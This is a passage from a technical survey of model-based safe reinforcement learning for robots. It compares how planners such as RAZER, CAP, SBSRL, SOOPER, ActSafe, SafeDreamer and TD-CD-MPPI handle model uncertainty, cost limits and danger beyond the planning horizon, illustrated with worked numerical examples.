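The main test of this rule during learning used a half-cheetah robot with an invisible ceiling at a height of 0.3. The environment added random disturbances when the robot's speed exceeded 6. The planners learned their models from scratch, collecting 150 episodes of 300 steps one at a time, for a total of 45,000 steps. Crossing the ceiling did not end an episode.

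Vlastelica and colleagues compared RAZER with a PETS planner that had the same penalty for rollouts that broke through the ceiling. RAZER had far fewer violations, though they report these only in plots, without exact counts. The comparison is fairer than one with a planner that ignores the ceiling, because the penalty is equal. But it still changes two things at once, since RAZER uses a Gaussian estimate instead of the share of rollouts that break through, and a threshold instead of a proportional penalty.

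With a high threshold $\delta$, RAZER's rule could be less cautious than that of PETS. If 40% of a plan's rollouts cross the ceiling, PETS subtracts $0.4w$, while RAZER with $\delta = 0.5$ would typically subtract nothing. RAZER's advantage should therefore depend on $\delta$. RAZER's formula implies that a higher $\delta$ permits more risk, but the caption of the results associates a higher $\delta$ with fewer violations. The caption may contain an error or use the opposite convention, so it is hard to tell which setting is best.

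RAZER can also penalise aleatoric uncertainty, independently of the ceiling. In a separate test on the noisy half-cheetah, the robot learned to run well sooner with this penalty. Without it, the planner mostly did not account for the noise, and the robot ran too fast and lost stability. Vlastelica and colleagues do not say whether the penalty was also active in the ceiling test. If it was, part of the reduction in violations could have come from slower, steadier running.

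#### Tests with a fixed model or the true simulator

RAZER's other tests give clearer evidence about single parts of the planner, but less about learning. In the BridgeMaze test, a robot must cross one of three bridges over lava to reach a platform. The middle bridge is the shortest, but random gusts can blow the robot off it. PETS and RAZER used the same learned model, trained on data from all parts of the maze. PETS reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. Adding a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty raised the success rate to up to 96%, although a very large penalty made the robot cautious and slow.

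Because the model was the same, this improvement came from how the planner scored its plans. The model had good data because Vlastelica and colleagues had first rewarded the robot for visiting states with high epistemic uncertainty. They measured how much of the maze this exploration covered, but did not report how often the robot fell into the lava while exploring, and those falls would also count as violations during learning.

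In the two remaining tasks, the planner simulated its plans in copies of the true simulator rather than in a learned model, with the same kind of random noise as in the environment. In the first, a robotic arm had to move a box across a table while noise loosened its grip over most of the distance. With the penalty on aleatoric uncertainty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only where the grip was reliable. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs, even with considerable noise.

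In the second, a four-legged robot had to lean forward over a fragile object without touching the space around it. With the limit on the probability of violation, the robot almost always satisfied the constraint, which it did not do with PETS, but its movements were slightly less accurate. These results support RAZER's use of a good risk estimate, but a robot that learns its model from data would also have to handle errors in the estimate.

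### What changed in each comparison

The table covers the main comparisons from the three studies and the later OmniSafe test. Four of them kept the same signal and search rule and changed only one other part of the planner: RCE versus CCE in OmniSafe, CARL's pessimism about reward, CARL's thresholds, and RAZER's penalty in the maze.

| Comparison | Risk measure | Signal | Search rule | Threshold or other setting |
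|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCE and CEM with penalty | Worst case instead of mean, according to the formulas | Same 0 or 1 cost | Feasible plans first instead of a penalty | Cost discount of 0.4 instead of 0.98 |
| RCE and CCE in OmniSafe | Worst case instead of mean | Same cost | Feasible plans first in both | Same cost limit |
| CARL with pessimism about reward and standard planner | Mean of the worst half instead of the overall mean | Same reward | Same | None |
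| CARL with penalty and standard planner | Mean in both | Adds predicted catastrophes | Same search, with a very large penalty | Adds a threshold of 0.5 |
| CARL with different thresholds | Same | Same | Same | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 |
| RAZER and PETS under the ceiling | Gaussian probability instead of the share of rollouts | Same forbidden region | Same search, with a fixed penalty per step | Adds the threshold $\delta$ |
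| RAZER and PETS in the maze | Adds a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty | Same reward | Same | Same learned model |

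## How much caution to apply as the model improves

A planner with too little caution drives into hazards while its model is still poor. Too much caution keeps it away from unfamiliar places, so it never collects the data that would show which are safe. The right amount changes during training because the model becomes more accurate in the places the robot visits.

Suppose a corridor has a predicted cost of 2 and the limit is 10. To allow for errors, the planner adds a margin of $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ to the prediction, where $n$ is the number of trips the robot has made through the corridor and $\kappa$ sets the level of caution. After four trips, $\kappa = 5$ gives a total of 4.5, so the robot can use the corridor again, and each trip shrinks the margin. With $\kappa = 20$ the total is 12, so the robot stays out. Because $n$ then stays at 4, the margin never shrinks and the corridor remains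 forbidden even if it is safe.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a small grid world. A short path to the goal carries a small chance of a very high cost, while a long path has a fixed cost within the limit. When the high cost was rare enough, a model-free agent that limited its CVaR took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious exploration, which they think came from overestimating the long path's cost. When they used low estimates of cost during exploration, the agent found the long path. This approach only makes sense where mistakes are tolerable, because low estimates also lead the agent into unfamiliar places that turn out to be dangerous.

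### CAP: expected cost plus a margin for model error

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to adjust the margin automatically. Their method is CAP, which had a low cost but also the lowest reward on PointGoal1 in OmniSafe's comparison. It starts from a bound on a policy's true expected cost $J$, given the cost $\hat J$ that the model predicts:

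$$J(\pi) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi) + \gamma\beta\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t D(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The expectation on the right averages over rollouts in the model, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The model's error, $D(s,a)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any set of next states. $\beta$ is the highest total cost that can follow from any state. If $D$ is 1% at some step, replacing the model with the real environment for that step changes the expected future cost by at most 1% of $\beta$. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the bound.

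The planner doesn't know $D$, so CAP uses an estimate $u$ that should never be lower than $D$. It then plans as if each step cost

$$c(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a),$$

where $\kappa = \gamma\beta$ according to the theory. A policy that keeps this inflated cost within the limit also keeps the true expected cost within it.

The bound is very loose over long horizons. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, but the bound adds 99 to the predicted cost for a model error of just 1% at every step.

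#### A guarantee for small problems

For problems with a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Ma and colleagues derive a suitable $u$ from the number of times $n(s,a)$ that the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that CAP selects during $K$ training episodes has a true expected cost within the limit. The guarantee assumes that costs are bounded and known to the planner, and that some policy satisfies the inflated constraint. No policy can satisfy that constraint until the agent has some data. CAP collects its first data with random actions, which the guarantee does not cover.

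The formula needs a lot of data even for a tiny problem. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on grids of 64 squares with four possible moves, for 30 rounds of 500 steps. With $\delta = 5\%$, the formula gives $u \approx 10.3/\sqrt{n}$. Since $D$ can't exceed 1, the formula gives no useful limit for a move until the agent has made it more than 100 times from the same square. The whole experiment averaged 59 tries of each move from each square. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint, so in practice they use $u = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and tune $\kappa$.

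#### What an ensemble leaves out

A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never visits the same state twice, so visit counts are of little use. In such problems, CAP takes $u$ from an ensemble of five networks. When the input is a list of state variables, $u$ is based on the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. This is an odd choice because that standard deviation estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the environment itself. A noisy patch of floor keeps its penalty even after a thousand crossings, and an unfamiliar patch gets a small penalty if every network predicts little noise there. For camera images, CAP uses the disagreement between the networks, which fits the theory better.

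Neither version guarantees that $u$ is at least as large as the model's error, so the proof no longer applies. If all five networks share an error, as in the wet-floor example, their disagreement can be close to zero, and then even a very large $\kappa$ adds almost nothing.

#### Adjusting the margin from measured costs

After each episode, CAP compares the cost $J$ it has just measured with the limit $C$ and updates

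$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J - C)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Take $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. An episode with a cost of 30 raises $\kappa$ to 0.70, and a following episode with a cost of 4 lowers it to 0.64. The increase comes only after the robot has incurred three times the permitted cost. There is also only one $\kappa$ for the whole environment, so a series of safe episodes in a familiar room lowers the margin just before the robot enters a new one.

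Adding up the updates over $N$ episodes shows what this rule can achieve:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;\le\; C + \frac{\kappa_N - \kappa_0}{\alpha N}.$$

In the example, the average cost over two episodes is 17, which equals $10 + 0.14/0.02$. If $\kappa$ stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero and the average cost over training ends up at or below the limit. This holds even if $u$ is a poor estimate of the error, provided that raising $\kappa$ eventually lowers the cost. But low-cost episodes can offset very high-cost ones, so this is much weaker than a guarantee for every episode. In their larger experiments, Ma and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales the updates, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to those runs.

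If the limit is zero, $J - C$ is never negative, so $\kappa$ cannot fall. The planner then becomes less cautious only where $u$ shrinks.

#### Experiments with fixed and adaptive penalties

On 100 randomly generated grids, CAP with an adaptive $\kappa$ selected no policy that exceeded the cost limit. Without a penalty, an average of 10 of the 30 policies exceeded it. A fixed $\kappa$ of 0.1 reduced that average to 0.7 but earned 8% less reward than the adaptive version. Ma and colleagues present these results as support for their guarantee, although the runs did not use the theorem's penalty. They also explain an unusually high reward in the first round by saying that CAP's first policy may violate the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero violations.

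They then tested two harder tasks. In one, the half-cheetah robot had to run at no more than about half the speed of an unconstrained expert. In the other, a car had to drive around a track using images from above, without its wheels ever skidding. In both, the planner used a constrained version of CEM that puts feasible plans first. An episode counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds the limit:

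| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: unsafe episodes (of 100) | Car: reward | Car: unsafe episodes (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1,588 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

The penalty clearly matters, since the half-cheetah planner without one exceeded the limit in 80 of 100 episodes. Adapting the penalty mostly improves reward. On both tasks, fixing $\kappa$ at 1 led to fewer unsafe episodes than adapting it, but also to less reward. A designer who knew the right weight in advance might not need to adapt it, but finding it by trial would mean accepting runs like the one with $\kappa = 0.1$, which had 70 unsafe episodes.

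With $\kappa = 10$, neither robot learned its task, and the car had more unsafe episodes than with $\kappa = 1$. If the penalty makes every plan infeasible, the planner ranks plans by inflated cost alone, so it may choose a more certain plan even when that plan makes the wheels skid. The increase in unsafe episodes could also be due to chance.

CAP still needed far less experience than model-free methods. One of these, FOCOPS, earned a slightly higher reward on the half-cheetah after a million steps, but had about 200 unsafe episodes during those steps.

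CAP shows that a planner can make an expected cost conservative without using a tail measure such as CVaR. It adds a margin $\kappa u$ to the expected cost to allow for errors in the model, but makes no extra allowance for known randomness.

### Requiring safety in every sampled model

A planner can replace the penalty with a requirement that policies be safe in every model from a set that fits the data so far. As data accumulate, the models differ less and the requirement becomes less strict, so there is no $\kappa$ to adjust. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called SBSRL.

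The main version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a mean and a standard deviation. One can also draw complete sets of dynamics from it at random. SBSRL draws $M$ such samples, $f^1, \dots, f^M$, before training. After each episode, it clips them to the range that the new data still allow. A policy $\pi$ is acceptable if

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M,$$

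where $J_c(\pi, f^m)$ is its expected cost over an episode in model $m$ and $d$ is the limit.

The margin $\Delta$ is necessary because none of the samples will match the real dynamics exactly. Vignola and colleagues choose $M$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one sample is within a distance $\zeta$ of the real dynamics for every state and action. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the expected costs in that sample and in reality then differ by at most

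$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{k}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $k$ is the number of state variables, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the environment's noise. A policy that is safe in every sample with this margin is therefore safe in reality too.

#### The guarantee and its price

With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the final policy and every policy that SBSRL selects during training have a true expected cost of at most $d$. A second theorem states that training ends after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy's reward is then within a chosen tolerance of the best that the method could have reached through gradual, safe changes from its starting policies. The theorem does not cover any better policy that the robot can reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

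Like the other guarantees in this section, the limit applies to expected cost, so a robot that spends one episode in 40 entirely inside a hazard would satisfy it at $d = 25$.

The theorem's requirements are extreme. With four state variables, episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a noise level of 0.1, $\Delta$ is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. Tightening the limit by only 1 would require the closest sample to match the real dynamics to within five millionths of a unit everywhere. The number of samples also depends on a constant $B$, which limits how far the real dynamics can depart from the initial model. For $B = 2$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula requires about 8,900 samples even if $\zeta$ is large, and many more if it is small, whereas the experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

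#### Planning online or training a policy

The Gaussian process version plans online, using iCEM, a more sample-efficient form of CEM, to search over action sequences. It simulates each sequence in all 30 samples. The search subtracts a fixed penalty when a sample exceeds the limit, so it doesn't strictly enforce the constraint. In the main experiments, it redraws the model at every step, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Vignola and colleagues compared this shortcut with keeping each sample for a whole rollout, but on only two simple tasks. Rewards were similar, and neither version violated the limit.

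A second version uses an ensemble of five neural networks for harder tasks. It trains a policy on simulated rollouts instead of planning online, with a separate estimate of future cost for each network. Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems do not apply to this version.

#### Results compared with using the mean

In simulated pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and reached nearly optimal reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the Gaussian process's mean prediction violated the limit on both tasks.

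The tests with neural networks compare the worst case with the mean more directly. One version required the predicted cost to be within the limit for every network, the other only on average. On five simulated tasks, with 25 training runs each, the two versions earned similar reward, but only the first satisfied the constraint in all runs. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, the first version kept the cost within the limit during 75 training episodes, while the second led to higher costs. The car experiment had only three runs per method.

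These comparisons partly fill the gap left by OmniSafe's table, because they vary how the method combines the models' predictions and measure cost during learning. They suggest that using the worst case over an ensemble helps in that period. But both versions had the same limit, so a stricter limit on the average might have worked as well. The networks also produced a trained policy, so the result may not carry over to an online planner with short rollouts.

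In a test of different ensemble sizes, five networks were enough to stay safe on the cart task. More networks kept the cost further below the limit but slightly reduced the reward. Planners that use the worst rollout similarly become more cautious as they take more samples.

### A pessimistic penalty with a safe fallback

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, return to a penalty but use it differently from CAP. Their method, SOOPER, begins with a policy that is safe but earns little reward. While the robot follows a newer policy, SOOPER repeatedly checks whether it could still switch back in time. Before each action $a_t$, it calculates

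$$\Phi = \text{discounted cost so far} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t),$$

where $Q$ is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking this action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the episode. The estimate adds $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. If $\Phi$ is below the limit, the robot takes the new action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6. The model predicts a further cost of 2 for taking the new action and then switching back to the safe policy. If the uncertainty penalty is 1.5, the total is 9.5 and the robot may proceed. If the penalty is 2.5, the total is 10.5 and the safe policy takes over. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the safe policy intervenes less often. Unlike CAP, SOOPER can react during an episode, before the cost exceeds the limit.

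Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The required $\lambda$ is again large because it grows with the length of the discounted future and shrinks as the noise level rises.

SOOPER trains its new policy on simulated rollouts instead of planning online. A simulated rollout ends wherever the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid these takeovers when it can earn more without them. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy, SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the limit on every task. On a real race car, it earned roughly twice the initial policy's reward while staying within the limit.

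#### Penalties compared with sampled models

Vignola and colleagues argue that penalties of this kind make a method more cautious than necessary. Suppose five models predict different speeds for a robot crossing a large empty hall, but all predict that it will stay clear of hazards. SOOPER still adds a penalty for the disagreement, while SBSRL adds none because the expected cost is zero in every model.

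The penalty has an advantage if the cost estimate is unreliable. If the hall contains a hazard that the classifier has not learned to recognise, SBSRL does not make the robot more cautious, while the penalty at least discourages the robot from relying on uncertain predictions.

Vignola and colleagues report that SBSRL earned more reward in simulation than the other methods that remained safe, including SOOPER. SBSRL and SOOPER started from the same offline training runs, which makes their comparison fairer, but they explore differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

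### Collecting data without leaving the safe set

An agent may learn very little from a policy that is safe in every plausible model. If the robot keeps repeating a familiar route, the models never improve elsewhere, so no new routes become acceptable. RAZER's planner counters this with a bonus for reaching uncertain states, and SOOPER adds a similar bonus during training.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) separates exploration from the task. For the first episodes, the agent ignores the reward. Among the policies that are safe in every plausible model, it chooses the one that passes through the most uncertain states. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent starts maximising reward within this larger set. Under assumptions much like those for SBSRL, *ActSafe* proves that every episode is safe with high probability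 and that the final policy is nearly optimal among those the method can reach. The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

SBSRL makes exploration a constraint by requiring each episode's policy to accumulate a minimum amount of predicted uncertainty. If the minimum is 5 and the most rewarding safe policy accumulates 7, the robot follows that policy. Once that policy accumulates only 3, the robot must follow a safe policy that is less rewarding but more informative. When no safe policy reaches 5, exploration ends because the model is accurate enough under every safe policy.

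On the pendulum task, SBSRL learned faster than ActSafe with three or five exploratory episodes. Vignola and colleagues also criticise exploration bonuses because their weight needs careful tuning. Their own minimum has the same problem to some extent. In their tests, setting it too high stopped exploration early and reduced the final reward, while setting it too low could slow learning.

ActSafe's experiments show both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. Its Gaussian process version plans online with iCEM and limits the highest cost among its simulated trajectories. On a pendulum and a cart, this version incurred no cost during ten episodes of learning, but it ended with a lower reward than a version that used only the mean prediction, which did incur costs. In Safety Gym tasks where the robot was rewarded only near the goal, a version of ActSafe for camera images did much better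 than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and exceeded the cost limit only once on one task.

### What each guarantee needs at the start

The methods differ in the prior knowledge they require and in how the experiments provided it:

| Method | What the guarantee requires | What the larger experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | Few enough states to count visits, and enough data for some policy to satisfy the inflated limit | 1,000 to 5,000 random steps |
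| ActSafe | A calibrated model and at least one policy known to be safe | 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations did not count |
| SOOPER | A calibrated model and a fallback policy that is safe in every plausible model | A policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data, including 2 million steps for PointGoal1 |
| SBSRL | An initial model with a known error bound, and a policy that is safe with a margin in every model within that bound | Recorded data, including 25,000 steps for the real car |

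ActSafe's warm-up is 20 times as long as the entire period in which Liu and colleagues counted violations for their robust planner. Researchers can therefore report safety throughout learning while leaving out the period when a planner with no prior data has most of its violations. As and colleagues justify the warm-up as a stand-in for data collected under supervision. This is realistic for some robots, but someone still has to collect the data safely. The race car's 25,000 steps were only about seven minutes of driving, but they came from a policy that was already safe.

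It is also difficult to guarantee that a model is calibrated. The theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL require a bound $B$ on how complex the unknown part of the dynamics can be. If the designer sets $B$ too low, the real dynamics may lie outside the set of plausible models, and the guarantee no longer holds. If $B$ is too high, no policy is safe in every plausible model, so the robot cannot begin. The designer cannot determine from dry-floor data alone which value of $B$ is large enough for wet floors.

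## Danger that lies beyond the planning horizon

Most of the online planners described so far judge a plan only by the steps that its rollouts cover. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 2 \text{ m}.$$

The planner simulates eight steps of 0.1 seconds, in which the robot travels at most 1.6 m. If the wall is 1.9 m away, no rollout reaches it. Every rollout has a cost of 0, so every risk measure is 0, as with a hazard that the classifier misses. Yet the robot can no longer avoid the collision, and even a perfect model would not help.

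The planner may not brake even when the wall comes within reach of its rollouts. The robot travels only 1.28 m during eight steps of full braking, so the planner can still find a plan with no predicted collision until the robot is about that far from the wall. If the robot starts braking only then, it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

A horizon can be long enough to reach the wall at top speed but too short to reveal that braking will fail. Ten steps at top speed cover 2 m, so from 1.9 m away, a rollout at that speed ends in a collision. Ten steps of full braking cover only 1.5 m, so that plan looks safe even though the robot is still moving at 1 m/s when the rollout ends. Detecting the collision under braking takes 16 steps, and checking whether braking works from any distance takes 20, the full stopping time. Alternatively, the designer can limit the robot's speed to 0.8 m/s, from which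 it can stop within eight steps.

### Discounting later costs

Discounting can also hide danger within the horizon. With the discount of 0.4 per step that Liu and colleagues use, a violation at the eighth step counts $0.4^7 \approx 0.0016$ times as much as one at the first. The first three steps account for 94% of the total weight.

This matters little if the planner rejects every plan with a predicted violation, but it matters much more if the planner subtracts a penalty from the reward. With $\lambda = 100$, a collision at the eighth step would lower a plan's score by only 0.16, so a small gain in reward could outweigh it. With a discount of 0.98, the same collision would lower the score by 87.

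### What a longer horizon costs

Extending the horizon from eight steps to 20 raises the number of values in the Point robot's plan from 16 to 40, which makes good plans harder to find. Model errors also accumulate over more steps. In the earlier example with a hazard 10 cm to the side of the predicted path, 11% of rollouts ended beyond the hazard's edge after eight steps and 34% after 25. The chance that at least one of five independent models predicts this rises from 43% to 88%. A worst-case planner would then usually reject the path, and if every route passes this close to a hazard, it may find no feasible plan.

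Part of this spread is artificial, because the rollouts follow a fixed sequence of actions, whereas the real robot would correct its course as it drifted. Koller and colleagues therefore include a simple steering correction in their predictions. If a model error pushes the robot 1 cm sideways at every step and the robot corrects half of its deviation each time, the deviation levels off at 2 cm instead of reaching 25 cm after 25 steps.

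They also measured how often planners failed at different horizons. In their simulation, a cart had to balance a pole while driving to a goal near the end of its rail. The baseline limited the probability of a violation within the horizon but ignored what came afterwards. Their own planner also had to ensure that the cart could return to a safe region. The table covers eight learning episodes in each of six runs:

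| Planning horizon | Failed episodes, baseline | Failed episodes, return to safety required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% |

Doubling the horizon from five steps to ten prevented most of the baseline's failures. At 15 steps there were nine failures in 48 episodes, up from five, but the difference could easily be chance. Koller and colleagues suggest that the planner had trouble finding a feasible plan at that length and had no fallback when it found none.

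### Terminal sets and backup controllers

The planner without failures considers two trajectories that share their first action. One looks 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead to make progress on the task. The other looks only two steps ahead, but must end in a terminal set, a region from which a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The safety part works as follows:

1. For each step, the planner calculates a region that should contain the system's true state with high probability.
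2. It accepts a plan only if all these regions satisfy the constraints and the last one lies entirely inside the terminal set.
3. The system executes the first action, and the planner looks for a new plan.
4. If the planner finds none, the system carries out the rest of the last accepted plan and then switches to the backup controller.

The last step protects the system when the search fails, because the previous plan already included a way back to safety.

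For the robot approaching the wall, a suitable terminal set contains every state in which the remaining distance is at least $v^2/(2a)$. With this set, a planning horizon of eight steps is enough. If the robot is 2.1 m from the wall, eight steps of full braking leave it 0.82 m away at 1.2 m/s. It needs 0.72 m to stop from there, so the planner accepts the plan. If the robot drove on for one more step before braking, no plan could end in the terminal set, so the planner makes it brake immediately.

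The designer could choose a smaller set that contains only states in which the robot has stopped. That set is easier to verify, but every eight-step plan would have to end at a standstill, so the robot could never drive faster than 0.8 m/s.

An error in the terminal set does not appear in the predicted costs. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 0.8 m/s², so it needs 2.5 m to stop. A planner that still assumes 1 m/s² accepts the plan from 2.1 m away with an estimated risk of 0, and the robot hits the wall at 0.8 m/s. Koller and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by deriving the backup controller from the true dynamics, which a robot learning from scratch would not know.

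Uncertainty about the planned steps makes the planner more cautious. It enlarges the predicted region at the end of the plan until that region no longer fits inside the terminal set. Koller and colleagues saw this when they used a similar planner to explore the dynamics of a pendulum. With a horizon of one step, the planner could hardly leave the terminal set. It gathered the most information with a horizon of four steps. At five steps, uncertainty about the final state slowed exploration.

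The cart completed 48 episodes without a failure, which rules out only failure probabilities above about 6%. With a five-step performance horizon, the cart stayed safe but made little progress, and its accumulated penalty for distance from the goal exceeded 1,000. At 15 steps, the penalty was 163, close to the baseline's average of 153 over its successful episodes.

A designer who has a backup controller but no formula for the terminal set can simulate the controller instead. The planner would still search over only eight actions, but it would add 20 steps of full braking to the end of every rollout. Any differences between the models' predictions of how well the robot brakes would then raise the estimated risk. But stopping is safe only if nothing can run into the robot. The SOOPER method of Wendl and colleagues replaces such a simulation with a learned estimate of the cost of switching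 to a safe policy.

The backup also has to take over early enough to prevent the collision. Kaypak and colleagues' recovery mode starts only after the search has repeatedly failed, which is early enough only if the planner's safety test accounts for braking distance.

### Learned estimates of later cost

If nobody can provide a backup controller, the planner can learn how much cost usually follows from a state. A cost value $V_c(s)$ estimates the expected future cost from state $s$ under a particular policy, with later costs discounted. The planner adds it to the end of each rollout:

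$$\hat C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c_t + \gamma^H V_c(s_H).$$

Temporal-difference learning trains this estimate from recorded transitions by moving $V_c(s_t)$ towards $c_t + \gamma V_c(s_{t+1})$. A collision first raises the value of the state just before it, then the values of earlier states. Eventually, the value should be close to 1 when the robot is 0.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, even though it has not hit anything yet.

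Until the data contain collisions, the value estimate may be close to 0 everywhere, so the planner cannot use it to detect danger beyond the horizon. An error $\epsilon$ in this estimate changes the plan's estimated cost by $\gamma^H\epsilon$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 8$, 92% of the error remains. The search also favours plans that end in states where the estimate of future cost is too low.

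A cost value is also an average, so it can hide the rare, costly outcomes that a tail measure is meant to capture. Suppose every rollout ends in a state with a 10% chance of a later collision that costs 1. The value adds about 0.1 to each rollout's cost, so CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is also about 0.1. If the planner could simulate the complete futures, CVaR would be 1.

#### LOOP

An early planner with a learned terminal value used it only for reward. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, call the method LOOP. They bound how much reward the planner can lose compared with the best policy:

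$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C_H + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\epsilon_v\Big],$$

where $C_H$ depends on the model's error, $\epsilon_p$ is the error of the search and $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the number that multiplies $\epsilon_v$ falls from 198 with one step to 24 with eight.

Sikchi and colleagues interpret the bound as a trade-off, in which planning further ahead reduces the effect of value errors but adds model errors. The bound does not always show the second effect. If the reward per step is at most $R_{\max}$ and the formula allows values up to the theoretical maximum $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the model's contribution is

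$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_m R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

at every horizon, where $\epsilon_m$ is the largest one-step model error. It grows with the horizon only if the values have a lower maximum. The bound therefore supports adding a learned value but does not by itself identify the best horizon.

The safe version, safeLOOP, adds up the discounted cost over the $H$ planned steps for each model and requires the highest total across models to stay within a limit. This constraint has no terminal value for cost, so the total would still be 0 with the wall 1.9 m away. The reward value might discourage the collision, but only if collisions reduce later reward.

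Sikchi and colleagues compared safeLOOP with safePETS, a safe version of PETS that has no terminal value. A simulated car had to follow a circle of radius 1 m at a set speed without going beyond a radius of 1.2 m. SafeLOOP learned to drift and earned more reward, while its safety was similar or slightly better, so looking further ahead mainly improved its driving. If OmniSafe's version uses the same constraint, its low cost in the earlier comparison did not come from a cost value either.

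In LOOP, the learned value can also describe the wrong behaviour, because it is trained for a separate policy network while the planner chooses the robot's actions. Sikchi and colleagues keep the policy and planner similar by basing the initial samples partly on the policy's actions and limiting the number of search rounds. Without this restriction, learning went poorly on a simulated walking task. A cost value would have the same problem, because how dangerous a state is depends on what the robot does next.

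#### SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, trained a cost value as well as a reward value. Their planner simulates trajectories in a learned model that can work from camera images, and ranks plans by reward only once enough of them pass a safety test. But they did not trust the cost value enough to use it in that test. Instead, they extrapolate from the planned steps:

$$\hat C' = \frac{L}{H}\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t,$$

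where $L$ is the length of an episode. With 15 planned steps and 1,000 steps per episode, an early violation with a cost of 1 counts as about 67. A plan without predicted violations still counts as 0, so with the eight-step horizon of the earlier example, all the plans of the robot 1.9 m from the wall would pass.

One version, OSRP-Lag, then uses the cost value to rank the plans that passed. It subtracts $\lambda$ times each plan's long-term cost from its reward and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the costs measured in earlier episodes. The robot would therefore brake early if the cost value reflected the danger and $\lambda$ were large enough.

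The closest test of the cost value compares OSRP-Lag with OSRP, which ranks the same kind of plans by reward alone. Huang and colleagues report that OSRP-Lag was more conservative on PointGoal2, a task with many obstacles. They attribute this to the cost value, although OSRP-Lag also adds an adjustable penalty.

In another comparison, a planner with the exact simulator but no cost value struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, which has moving obstacles. Model error cannot explain this, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to the limited horizon, but a poor search could also have contributed. Their best-known result, a 94.3% lower cost than comparable model-based methods, comes from a third version that trains a policy on simulated rollouts and does not plan online.

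### TD-CD-MPPI: violations that reduce future reward

Crestaz, De Matteis and colleagues (2025), in *TD-CD-MPPI*, combine a learned terminal value with a different way of handling constraints in MPPI. They treat a violation as if it might end the trajectory, so that the robot would lose part of its future reward. At each step $h$, the controller calculates

$$\delta_h = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{\max(c_{i,h},\,0)}{c_i^{\max}}\Big),$$

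where $c_{i,h}$ is the amount by which the plan violates constraint $i$. The designer chooses the maximum reduction $p_i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violations among the sampled plans. The plan's score is then

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H} D_h r_h + D_{H+1}V(x_{H+1}), \qquad D_h = \prod_{k=0}^{h}\gamma_0(1-\delta_k),$$

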